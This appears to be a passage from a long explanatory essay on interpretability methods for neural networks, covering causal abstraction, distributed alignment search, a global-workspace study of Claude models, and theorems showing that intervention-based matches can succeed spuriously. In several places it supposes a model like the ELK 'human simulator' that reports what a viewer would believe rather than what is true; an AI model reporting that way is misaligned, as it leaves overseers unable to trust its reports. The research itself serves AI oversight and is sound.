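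A causal model is a set of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from others. Computer programs and neural networks both fit this description. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule and fixing its value, then letting the rest of the model run as usual.

An interchange intervention fixes a variable at the value it had in a different run. The Stanford AI Lab explains this with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores their sum S, and then adds the third. For the base input (1, 3, 5), this algorithm computes S = 4 and outputs 9. For the source input (4, 5, 6), it computes S = 9 and outputs 15. If we run the base input again with S fixed at 9, its value from the source run, the output is 9 + 5 = 14.

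If a researcher suspects that a neuron stores S, she can copy its value from the network's source run into its base run. If the network then outputs 14, she has some evidence for her guess. If the two models' outputs match after such swaps on all inputs, the neuron plays the same causal role as S. She doesn't need to know which value represents a sum of nine, because the source run supplies it.

An alignment map, τ, translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Write L[i](x) for all the values in the network when it runs on input x under intervention i, and use H in the same way for the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input and every permitted intervention,

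τ(L[i](x)) = H[τ(i)](τ(x))

We have to get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result (left) or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm (right).

Trained networks seldom meet this condition exactly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score low if it reaches its answers by a different method from the algorithm's.

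### A network that compares pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a network small enough to check by hand. Its input is four numbers, each 0 or 1, split into two pairs. It outputs "true" if both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the numbers are equal in both pairs or different in both. Psychologists use tasks like this to test abstract reasoning in children and animals.

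The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, and B₂ records whether the second pair does. The algorithm outputs "true" exactly when B₁ = B₂.

The network has two hidden layers of four neurons each. It uses the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer computes

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), n₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), n₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

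Let a = n₁ + n₂ and b = n₃ + n₄. Then a is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and b does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output neuron adds these with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, then applies ReLU to the sum. An output of 0 counts as "true" and anything above 0 as "false".

| First pair | Second pair | Sum before the last ReLU | Output | Answer |
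|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches (a = 0) | matches (b = 0) | 0 | 0 | true |
| differs (a = 1) | matches (b = 0) | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | false |
| matches (a = 0) | differs (b = 1) | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | false |
| differs (a = 1) | differs (b = 1) | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | true |

The last two weights must be negative. If they were +0.99, the input (0, 1, 0, 1) would produce 1.98 and count as "false", although the two values in each pair differ. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) subtract the corresponding terms in a larger network for the same task.

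The hypothesis is that n₁ and n₂ together play the role of B₁, with equal values standing for "matches". In the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second differs, so the network outputs 0.01, or "false". The intervention replaces n₁ and n₂ with their values from a run on any input that begins (0, 1). This changes them from (0, 0) to (0, 1), so a becomes 1 while b is still 1, and the network outputs 0, or "true". The algorithm gives the same result, because changing B₁ to "differs" makes it equal to B₂.

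The 16 possible base inputs and 16 possible sources give 256 interventions on the first pair. In each, the network's output depends only on *a* from the source and *b* from the base, so the table covers them all. The network's output always matches the algorithm's, so the accuracy is 100 percent.

A slightly wrong hypothesis gets a lower score. Suppose the researcher thinks that n₁ alone plays the role of B₁. In the example, n₁ is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and the network still answers "false". Over all 256 interventions, this hypothesis agrees with the algorithm 176 times, or 69 percent. A hypothesis that picked a neuron with no effect on the output would agree 128 times, or 50 percent. A reader needs this baseline to see that 69 percent is a real but partial match.

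Although Geiger, Harding and Icard do not present it that way, the hypothesis has the form of a Ramsey sentence: there are states B₁ and B₂ such that the first pair of inputs determines B₁, the second pair determines B₂, and the output is "true" exactly when B₁ and B₂ agree. The inputs and outputs are the anchor terms. Lewis's example of a machine identified by its laws of operation was a definition of this kind, in which the role was entirely computational. Interchange-intervention accuracy measures how close a candidate comes to filling the role.

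### What the score leaves out

An algorithm can get a perfect score without being a causal abstraction of the network. The condition for causal abstraction compares every variable, but interchange-intervention accuracy compares only outputs. In an Alignment Forum post, a researcher who signs as Erik gives the extreme example of a network whose output never changes. Any algorithm with the same constant output scores 100 percent, even if the network performs none of its intermediate steps. The same can happen on a smaller scale whenever part of an algorithm does not affect its result.

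Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis by making only those changes to the network that should leave the algorithm's values as they were, and checking whether the output stays the same. In the equality network, the two values in a first pair of (1, 0) differ, as do those in (0, 1), so B₁ is the same for both pairs. Replacing the values of n₁ and n₂ for one pair with those for the other should therefore leave the output unchanged, and it does, because a is 1 in both cases. Causal scrubbing also makes separate copies of any neuron that affects the output by several routes, so that each route can receive values from a different input.

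The two methods can give different results because causal scrubbing compares averages over many inputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, while interchange-intervention accuracy counts each mismatch. According to Erik, each method probably accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

### Distributed alignment search

In the equality network, each variable of the algorithm has its own pair of neurons, but training rarely separates variables this cleanly. The second version of the toy vault, for example, stored u and v, two mixtures of the lamp and diamond variables. An engineer who swapped u or v between runs would change the lamp and the diamond together, and would wrongly conclude that the network had no diamond variable.

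*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network adds their values, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive. For the base input (0, 1), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and the result is −1.2, or "false". Suppose we want to change p to 1. Copying the first neuron from a run on (1, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false", although "1 and 1" is true. If we instead rotate the neuron values from both runs back by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate from the (1, 1) run into the base run, and rotate forward again, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. The result is then 0.08, or "true".

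Here the researchers chose the angle themselves. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a suitable rotation for a trained network.

1. The researcher writes the algorithm, then chooses a layer of the network and the number of dimensions to assign to each variable.
2. She picks a base input and a source input, and uses the algorithm to work out what the output should be if the variable took its value from the source.
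3. She runs the network on both inputs and applies the same rotation R to the layer's activations in each run.
4. In the rotated base activations, she replaces the chosen dimensions with those from the source, undoes the rotation, and lets the network finish.
5. She compares the network's output with the algorithm's and uses gradient descent to adjust R so that the two agree more often.

If P keeps the chosen dimensions and Q keeps the rest, the fourth step gives the layer the new activations

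R⁻¹(Q R h_base + P R h_source)

The network's weights stay fixed, so training changes only how the researcher divides up the activations. After training on many pairs of inputs, she reports the interchange-intervention accuracy of the final rotation.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on networks they had trained to do the task with two pairs. Each object was now a random vector instead of a 0 or 1, and the networks answered perfectly even for vectors that were not in the training data. They tried three algorithms that all solve the task but store different intermediate values. They also compared DAS with two methods that do not rotate the activations. The table gives the best accuracy in the first layer.

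| What the algorithm stores | DAS | Search over groups of neurons | Unrotated match closest to the DAS result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object came first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The network therefore appears to compute the two relations in its first layer and store them in combinations of neurons. In the second layer, the best score for both relations was only 0.67. The researchers also checked whether the part of the activations that played the role of "the first pair matches" actually recorded the objects themselves. They searched it for a smaller part that stored the first object, and scored no better than chance.

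A search this flexible might succeed on any network, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran it on networks with random weights, which answered at chance. DAS could not raise the score in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. The researchers regarded this test as a check that DAS cannot create new behaviour from random structure, but it also shows that the search can exploit some of that structure when the network is large enough. The scores in the table come from the same data that DAS used to find the rotation, and each is the best of three runs.

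### A perfect score in a language model

The second experiment used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The researchers took a version already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained it further on pairs of sentences that differ by one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments".

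The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car". With 256 dimensions for each variable, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, compared with 0.67 in the seventh and 0.86 in the eleventh. The closest match without rotation scored 0.51.

The researchers then used a second rotation to divide the part that played the role of "the first word entails the second" into smaller parts. Swapping one of these had almost exactly the same effect as swapping the first word, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. The original part therefore recorded the two words rather than the relation between them. Swapping the whole part still worked because moving both words to another run also moves their relation. So a perfect score does not establish that the network has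 computed the relation by that layer, since a later layer could still compute it.

This matters for any attempt to read a human concept from a network. Suppose the part of the network matched to "the diamond is safe" stored two facts from which later layers compute whether the diamond is safe. An engineer could still swap that part's activations between runs and get the expected results, but she could not read the answer from them without doing the remaining computation herself.

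Many later studies apply similar methods to language models, on subjects from arithmetic to sentiment. As Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, this work assumes that linear operations such as rotation are enough to find the relevant variables. They knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that required a nonlinear operation, although researchers have found such a variable in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols.

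### From causal role to content

Even a variable that plays its role perfectly might not represent anything. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a state represents a property, for the purposes of a task, if it meets three conditions from Harding's earlier work.

- **Information.** The state carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to do the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The state can be wrong about the property.

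In one version of Geiger, Harding and Icard's example, the second pair of inputs stands for two faces, each smiling or frowning. B₂ then carries information about whether the expressions match, and the output depends on it. If both faces are smiling and we force B₂ to "differs", B₂ misrepresents the faces and the output is wrong. They suggest that the neurons n₃ and n₄ inherit this content because they play the role of B₂. They connect this with functionalism, the view in philosophy of mind that mental states are whatever plays certain causal roles.

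For simplicity, the argument assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content, so they again serve as anchors. If the inputs stood for arrows pointing up or down, the same neurons would represent sameness of direction. We cannot determine from the output alone which value of B₂ means "matches". If we exchange "matches" and "differs" in both B₁ and B₂, B₁ and B₂ still agree in exactly the same cases, so the answer is the same. Only the connection to labeled inputs rules out the exchange.

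A second circuit in the same paper raises another problem for the suggestion. It computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four inputs. It also computes whether the first pair matches, D₁, but nothing depends on D₁. We can still translate this circuit into the algorithm by letting B₁ be D₁ and B₂ be whether D₁ and D₂ agree. To set B₁ to "matches", a researcher fixes D₁ at 1 and replaces the rule for D₂ with one that compares only the second pair. The circuit then gives the same answers as the algorithm.

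Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the circuit meets all three conditions, but they admit that one might strongly deny that it runs the algorithm. That doubt seems reasonable, because the researcher has rebuilt part of the circuit to get the effect she wanted. How strong the evidence from a match is depends on which changes we allow, and a 2025 theorem shows that this difficulty is general.

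### Does the computational role settle the world role?

When the vault's owner asks about the diamond, she means an object with a role in the world, whereas intervening on a model's activations reveals their role in its computation. A small extension of the toy vault shows when the computational role is enough to determine the role in the world.

Let d be 1 if the network infers that the diamond is on the plinth, and t be 1 if it infers that someone has put a picture in front of the lens. Let c be 1 if either is 1. The next camera frame shows a diamond whenever c is 1. The engineer's algorithm has one variable, "diamond present", which determines what the frame shows. She tests it on quiet nights and on thefts in full view of the camera, so t is always 0.

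If she copies either d or c from a quiet night into a theft, the diamond reappears in the predicted frame. Both candidates are 100 percent accurate, so c is the kind of mimic that was a problem for the direct translator.

She can do better if the network also predicts the scale reading, and if that prediction depends on d alone. Copying c from a quiet night into a theft restores the diamond in the frame but leaves the scale at zero, whereas her algorithm predicts ten grams. Copying d restores both. Intervention can therefore separate the two variables on inputs where no probe could, because their values are always equal. It also needs no examples of tampering, which is an advantage over methods that rely on labeled answers.

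The advantage holds only when some output distinguishes the candidates. The scale would not help with the glass copy, which weighs the same as the diamond. SmartVault's predictor outputs only video, so a variable like c could pass every test on inputs without tampering. Adding inputs with tampering would bring back the problem of labeling them. Matching a variable's computational role therefore establishes its role in the world only to the extent that the anchored inputs and outputs, and the cases she tests, are tied to the world.

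### Looking for a workspace

The gap between the two roles disappears when the question is about the machine's own processing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ask such a question about Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that most of the brain's processing is specialised and unconscious, but that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that many processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues turned this theory into a role with five parts. The contents of a workspace should be available for verbal report, respond to instructions, carry the intermediate steps of reasoning, serve many different tasks, and make up only a small share of what the model represents.

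They began with verbal report. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the model's final layer, at the same word and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This average, which they call the Jacobian lens, gives a direction in the activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. An activation along the "spider" direction tends to make the model say "spider" at some point if the occasion arises.

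To test the role, the researchers swapped concepts. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and the "spider" direction is active in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how far the activation pointed along "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed to 6. Unlike an interchange intervention, this swap takes no values from another run. On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, the swap produced the new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

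Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth, which suggests that the "spider" direction does not simply contain some "8". To test whether other parts of the activations might play the same role, the researchers built a separate probe for each middle step and divided it into a part made of lens directions, with 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer in 61 percent of cases, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28 percent. The remainder's figure fell to 6 percent when they held the lens directions fixed.

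The match was weaker when the same swap was tested on many tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the answers about the capital, language and continent. Across 16 tasks involving countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or stores them inside it along directions that the lens misses.

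The researchers separated correlation from role most clearly in an experiment with Spanish passages. The word "Spanish" was readable through the lens whether the model was naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage, or checking for a sentence in another language. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations. The model labelled the passage French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. A probe would have found the same information in all four tasks, but the model used this representation of it in only two. The experiment covered only eight passages, though the results were nearly uniform.

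Of the five parts of the role, the link with verbal report is the weakest evidence, because the lens finds directions by their effect on what the model says, which almost guaranteed that link. The other four parts are the real test. The words the lens attaches to directions also need careful interpretation. They describe what the model is disposed to say, and a model that works like the human simulator is disposed to say only what a viewer would believe.

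Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, assessed how well it fits the model at Anthropic's invitation. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes many parallels, including limited capacity and broad availability, as well as differences. In the brain, information enters the workspace through a sudden, all-or-nothing process called ignition, which the experiments do not fully demonstrate in the model. Recurrent activity, which sustains the brain's workspace, is largely absent from the model. The model's workspace also seems to hold about 25 concepts at once, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Later analyses suggested that the 25 concepts amount to about six distinct ideas.

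Gurnee and colleagues claim that something in the model has most of the global workspace's functions, which makes it a near-realization in Lewis's sense. They do not claim that the model has the brain's full architecture. A neuroscientist who considers ignition or recurrence essential could accept every measurement and still say that the model has no global workspace.

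## 2025: when matching by intervention succeeds too easily

Distributed alignment search rotates a network's activations before it looks for a variable in them. Rotation suits the common view that networks store concepts along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this freedom makes the test uninformative. Under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the same task by some reversible function, so that every swap of values between runs has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

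### Matching a network to the wrong algorithm

A small version of the vault shows how this can happen. This example is not from the paper. A network predicts the glint from two inputs: S is 1 when the lamp is on, and D is 1 when the diamond is in place. Two hidden neurons copy S and D, and the network predicts a glint if their sum is above 1.5.

A roundabout algorithm for the same task first works out M, which is true if S and D are equal, and then predicts a glint if M is true and the lamp is on. It is right for all four inputs, but the network never compares S with D, so it would be odd to say that the network runs this algorithm.

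A researcher can still get a perfect score by re-encoding the hidden layer, which means replacing each pair of activations with a pair of new coordinates.

| Lamp (S) | Diamond (D) | Activations | M | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | true | (1, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | false | (2, 2) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | false | (3, 3) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | true | (4, 4) |

She lets the first coordinate stand for M, with 1 and 4 meaning "true". Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so the second still holds all the information the algorithm needs about the base run.

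To swap M, she takes the first coordinate from the source run and the second from the base run. Suppose the source has the lamp off and no diamond, and the base has the lamp on and no diamond. The result is (1, 3). No input produces this pair, so she can choose which activations it stands for. In the algorithm, M is now true and the lamp is on, so there should be a glint, and she picks activations that sum to more than 1.5, such as 3 and 0. Of the 12 mixed pairs, three should produce a glint and nine should not, and she gives each pair its own activations with a sum on the correct side of 1.5. The network and the algorithm then agree on all 16 possible swaps.

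The proof does much the same for each layer of a larger network. It makes five assumptions.

- **Countable inputs.** We could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images. It allows the re-encoding to give every state its own number in every coordinate.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, have this property with probability one when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding.
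- **Reachable answers.** For every layer and every possible answer, some activations in that layer lead to that answer. Slightly different activations then lead to it too, so the supply for mixed states never runs out. A language model may have words that it can never rank first, but this seems to be uncommon.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with a neuron to spare in each layer. The spare neuron does the job of the second coordinate in the table.
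- **Correct answers.** The network does the task, so it already agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The theorem covers only swaps that use values some input can produce, but those are the swaps that researchers usually make.

In the example, all the reasoning about M is in the researcher's table. The network only supplies activations that lead to one answer or the other. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting. The construction also means that a search with no limit on re-encodings can never show that a concept is missing, because a network that is large enough and gives the right outputs will always contain something that fills the role.

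### Newman's objection in a network

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether physical systems count too easily as running programs. Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out that if running a program requires only some mapping from physical states to program states, such mappings are easy to find. A common reply was that the mapping must also respect causes and counterfactuals. David Chalmers, for example, required each component of a computational state to have its own counterpart in the system. Geiger and colleagues note that Sutter and colleagues do not discuss this debate, but read their theorem as an even stronger argument of the same kind, one that probably defeats the causal definitions too.

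Newman's objection to Russell is a closer relative for anyone interested in role definitions.

| | Newman's objection | The 2025 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What we may choose freely | The relation between the things | The variables into which we divide the activations |
| What has to be large enough | The number of things | The number of distinct states, layers and neurons |
| What stays anchored | Nothing, or only words for observable things | Inputs, outputs, the order of the layers, and causation within the network |
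| What a match establishes | How many things there are and, if observable words are anchored, that the observable predictions are right | That the network is large enough and gives the right outputs |

The two arguments differ most over causation. Requiring real causation was enough to exclude an arbitrary list of pairs like Newman's. But the swaps in the theorem are real interventions, and their effects pass through the network's own weights. Because the researcher can invent the variables while leaving the causal relation unchanged, requiring causation constrains the match much less.

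The theorem is also easier to test against new evidence than Newman's relation, because a re-encoding learned from examples makes predictions about other inputs, and these can be wrong. Once Newman has listed the pairs in his relation, nothing we learn about the teaspoon, the Moon and Lake Geneva can count against it.

The theorem applies equally to algorithms with the same outputs. Under its assumptions, an engineer could match SmartVault's predictor equally well to an algorithm that tracks the diamond and to one that tracks only what a viewer would believe, provided both predict the same video.

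### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable re-encoding exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train re-encodings. They used reversible neural networks, varied their complexity by changing their size, and compared them with a rotation and with no re-encoding.

The first task was to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. A rotation found the two relations in the early layers, but its accuracy fell substantially in the third. The more flexible re-encoding was nearly perfect in all three layers, so its accuracy gave no evidence about where the network computes the relations. In networks with random weights, which cannot do the task, the most complex re-encodings still scored over 80 percent. As training went on, simpler re-encodings gradually caught up.

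For one algorithm, which stores the first object itself, the score stayed at about 50 percent even with the flexible re-encoding. The network had apparently not lost the information, since 1,280,000 different inputs all produced different activations. When Sutter and colleagues trained the re-encoding on only 1,000 examples, it matched more than 99 percent of them. With 1,280,000 examples, it could not get above 55 percent even on the examples it had trained on. The re-encoding apparently had enough capacity to memorise 1,000 examples but not 1,280,000.

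The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA.

Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But the re-encoding matched the algorithm with 100 percent accuracy to models of every size when their weights were random, and less accurately to the two smaller models after training. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network gives correct answers. The re-encoding probably succeeds in them because each swap rewrites part of the activations, which can steer the model to an answer it would not have reached on its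 own.

The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training. A re-encoding with eight layers was close to perfect throughout training, even before that step. Re-encodings with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. A rotation came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's progress. This suggests that a rotation's score reflects something about the model, while the eight-layer re-encoding's score mostly reflects the re-encoding itself. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but admit that they cannot justify it formally. They add that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a rotation may learn some of the task.

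### Two algorithms and 159 matches

A match can fail to be unique even if the researcher re-encodes nothing. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, that they could check every group of neurons. They tested two algorithms that give the same outputs.

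| Inputs | First algorithm: at least one is 1 | First algorithm: not both are 1 | Second algorithm: only the first is 1 | Second algorithm: only the second is 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | false | true | false | false | false |
| 0, 1 | true | true | false | true | true |
| 1, 0 | true | true | true | false | true |
| 1, 1 | true | false | false | false | false |

The first algorithm outputs "true" when both of its intermediate variables are true, and the second when either of its own is. Swaps did not show which algorithm the network runs, because both matched it perfectly, even though they would respond differently to a change in an intermediate variable. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches when they counted the different groups of neurons that could fill each role. In a separate search, they found 85 different parts of the network that could each compute "exclusive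 or" alone without error.

These candidates are harder to dismiss than the table for M, because they are ordinary groups of neurons. They are rival realizers, so they violate Lewis's requirement that exactly one candidate fit the role. This result from a network with six hidden neurons may not hold for large networks, but nobody could run the same exhaustive check on a large network to find out.

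Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation has to be unique. An engineer who only wants to predict and control the network could accept any explanation that works. If we want to understand the network, we may need stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that support the same explanation. In practice, the owner of the vault needs to know whether two perfect matches could give different answers about the diamond.

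### The right effects with the wrong causes

Swapping values directly tests a variable's effects but is a weaker test of its causes. To identify the causes, the researcher can only observe how the variable's value differs between inputs, and two possible causes may always occur together.

Suppose a network uses a weight sensor and a camera, each of which reads 1 for "present", to decide whether the diamond is present. One hidden neuron copies the weight sensor and determines the answer. Another copies the camera but has no effect on the answer. The two sensors agree in all recorded cases.

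Someone now proposes that the camera reading determines the first neuron, which in turn determines the answer. This proposal passes the test for a causal abstraction on the recorded inputs, because the camera reading always equals the neuron's normal value and overwriting the neuron always changes the answer as predicted. But the proposal is wrong about the cause. On any night when the weight sensor reads 1 and the camera reads 0, the network will answer "present", although the proposed algorithm predicts "absent".

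In an online discussion of a puzzle with this structure, one reader objected that any abstraction depends on the choice of inputs. We can always imagine another network that behaves identically on every input tried so far but follows a different rule on the next one. The puzzle's inventor agreed, but considered the wrong prediction a symptom of an earlier problem, which was that the abstraction already misdescribed the mechanism on the original inputs. Another reader suggested adding the condition that the sensors agree. That would prevent the wrong prediction, but the abstraction would still attribute to the camera what the weight sensor does.

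An engineer can fix this case by setting the two sensors separately. The fix is harder when the correlated causes are features of text, such as a speaker's honesty and the truth of what she says, because nobody can simply set one and leave the other alone.

A swap can also create the causal connection that it seems to reveal. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. The example involves two directions in the activations. One differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it is the same for all ordinary inputs but would change the output if activated.

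The toy vault already has a variable of the first kind, h₅, which copies the diamond variable h₃ and affects nothing. Add a dormant variable z that is 0 in every ordinary run, and let the predicted scale reading be

W = 10h₃ + 20z

An engineer now swaps the part of the activations that lies along the diagonal between h₅ and z. Without the diamond, (h₅, z) is (0, 0), and with it, (1, 0). Copying the diagonal part from a run with the diamond into a run without it changes (0, 0) to (½, ½). Since z is now ½, the network predicts ten grams, as if the diamond were there. Copying the other way changes (1, 0) to (½, −½), and the prediction falls from ten grams to zero. The diagonal passes every test that uses the scale, although h₃ has not changed. A 45-degree rotation is enough to find the diagonal, so limiting the search to rotations does not exclude it.

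Makelov and colleagues regarded such matches as illusions because they rely on a direction that has no effect on the rest of the network. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Makelov's co-author Atticus Geiger, replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly along such directions, so relying on one does not by itself show that a match is spurious.

*Parasite Features* extends the problem to directions that the network does use, but for unrelated purposes. English speakers choose "he" or "she" by gender, and "is" or "are" by number. The researchers invented a rule that women take plural verbs and looked for it in Pythia-1B, a competent model of English. Their search used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two dimensions. When they swapped the resulting variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, plural verbs became more likely. The search had combined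 a direction that separates the sentences by gender with one that influences the verb's number.

In role terms, one direction has the right causes and the other has the right effects, but only the researcher's intervention connects them. The paper proves that if a network has two such directions and the groups of inputs are far enough apart, some reversible linear map produces a perfect match. A similar theorem holds for rotations alone, under stricter conditions.

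The paper's addition example is more believable than its rule about women and plural verbs, so it could more easily mislead. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, and it might do this by storing whether to carry a one. If so, swapping "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers could not find this variable with rotations. Using the slightly more flexible map, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found one that worked well in swaps. But when they erased the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Erasing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 percent.

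They caution that a model may compensate for an erased part, and that Llama may still store the carry in some nonlinear form. Their other evidence is that, in both spurious cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that steered the output. But the two directions could line up for the real rule that plural subjects take plural verbs.

### What each restriction costs

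Lewis answered Putnam by allowing only natural referents, and the replies to the theorem also restrict the candidates. The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, which excludes the table for M because no linear re-encoding of the two neurons would pass all 16 swaps. But a researcher then needs a reason to think that the network stores the concept linearly, and as Sutter and colleagues observe, she cannot learn this from a method that assumes it. If the network stores the concept nonlinearly, she will wrongly conclude that it is missing.

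Allowing only linear maps also leaves the problems of the dormant pathway and parasite features unsolved. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot enlarge the activations. This restriction could block spurious matches that depend on amplifying a small difference, but rotations satisfy it and can still find parasite features.

A second approach is to penalise complicated maps. The researcher's table for M needs an entry for every mixed pair, or n² − n entries for n states. Four states need 12, and a thousand need 999,000. If the network really stored M, a short description would cover any number of states. It therefore makes sense to report a map's complexity along with its accuracy, and to try the same map on an untrained network.

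It is less clear how much complexity a given level of accuracy should justify. Researchers who trained probes faced the same question and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it. A heavy penalty on complexity may also reject the right answer, as Christiano and colleagues found with their own penalty.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) assumes a correct abstraction and studies which changes of representation preserve it. That could help an engineer keep a match she already trusts, but it does not show her which match to trust.

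The remaining option is to require the re-encoding to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested this with the sentences about Juana and Kristi, and the flexible re-encoding failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The new inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs, because the re-encodings for random networks did well on unseen examples of the same kind.

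Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to explore which translations to allow. They raise other possibilities, such as limiting which internal states can represent anything, or adding an independent account of what a state represents. They also suggest a more hopeful reading of the theorem, since researchers usually present it as good news when other results show that an agent that behaves successfully must have a corresponding structure inside it. This reading does not help someone who wants to know about a particular diamond, because the theorem supplies the structure for every algorithm that fits the behaviour.

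Testing on new inputs works well for names, because anyone can write another sentence and know the right answer. In the vault, the inputs that would distinguish a good match from a bad one include thefts that fool every sensor. Getting correct labels for those thefts is the problem the ELK report describes.

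## 2025 onwards: limiting matches to variables that different models share

A researcher could limit which variables she looks for, instead of allowing only linear maps to translate a network's activations. She would accept a match only if other learners would arrive at the same variable. This relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners facing the same world tend to arrive at the same high-level variables.

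John Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, is a leading advocate of the hypothesis. His standard example is a box of gas. Every collision magnifies uncertainty about how the molecules are moving, so after a short time nobody can predict where a particular molecule will be. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box still help with prediction. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth argues that this holds equally for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it is a fact about the gas.

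Lewis's preference for natural properties also relied on the world to limit the candidates, but his standard is hard to apply outside physics. The natural abstraction hypothesis instead favours variables useful for prediction. Researchers can state this standard mathematically and test whether trained networks converge on the same variables.

### Two conditions on a variable

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) define a natural latent by two conditions on a latent variable Λ and two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂.

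- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows Λ, learning X₁ does not help to predict X₂: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either piece of data is enough to work out Λ: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

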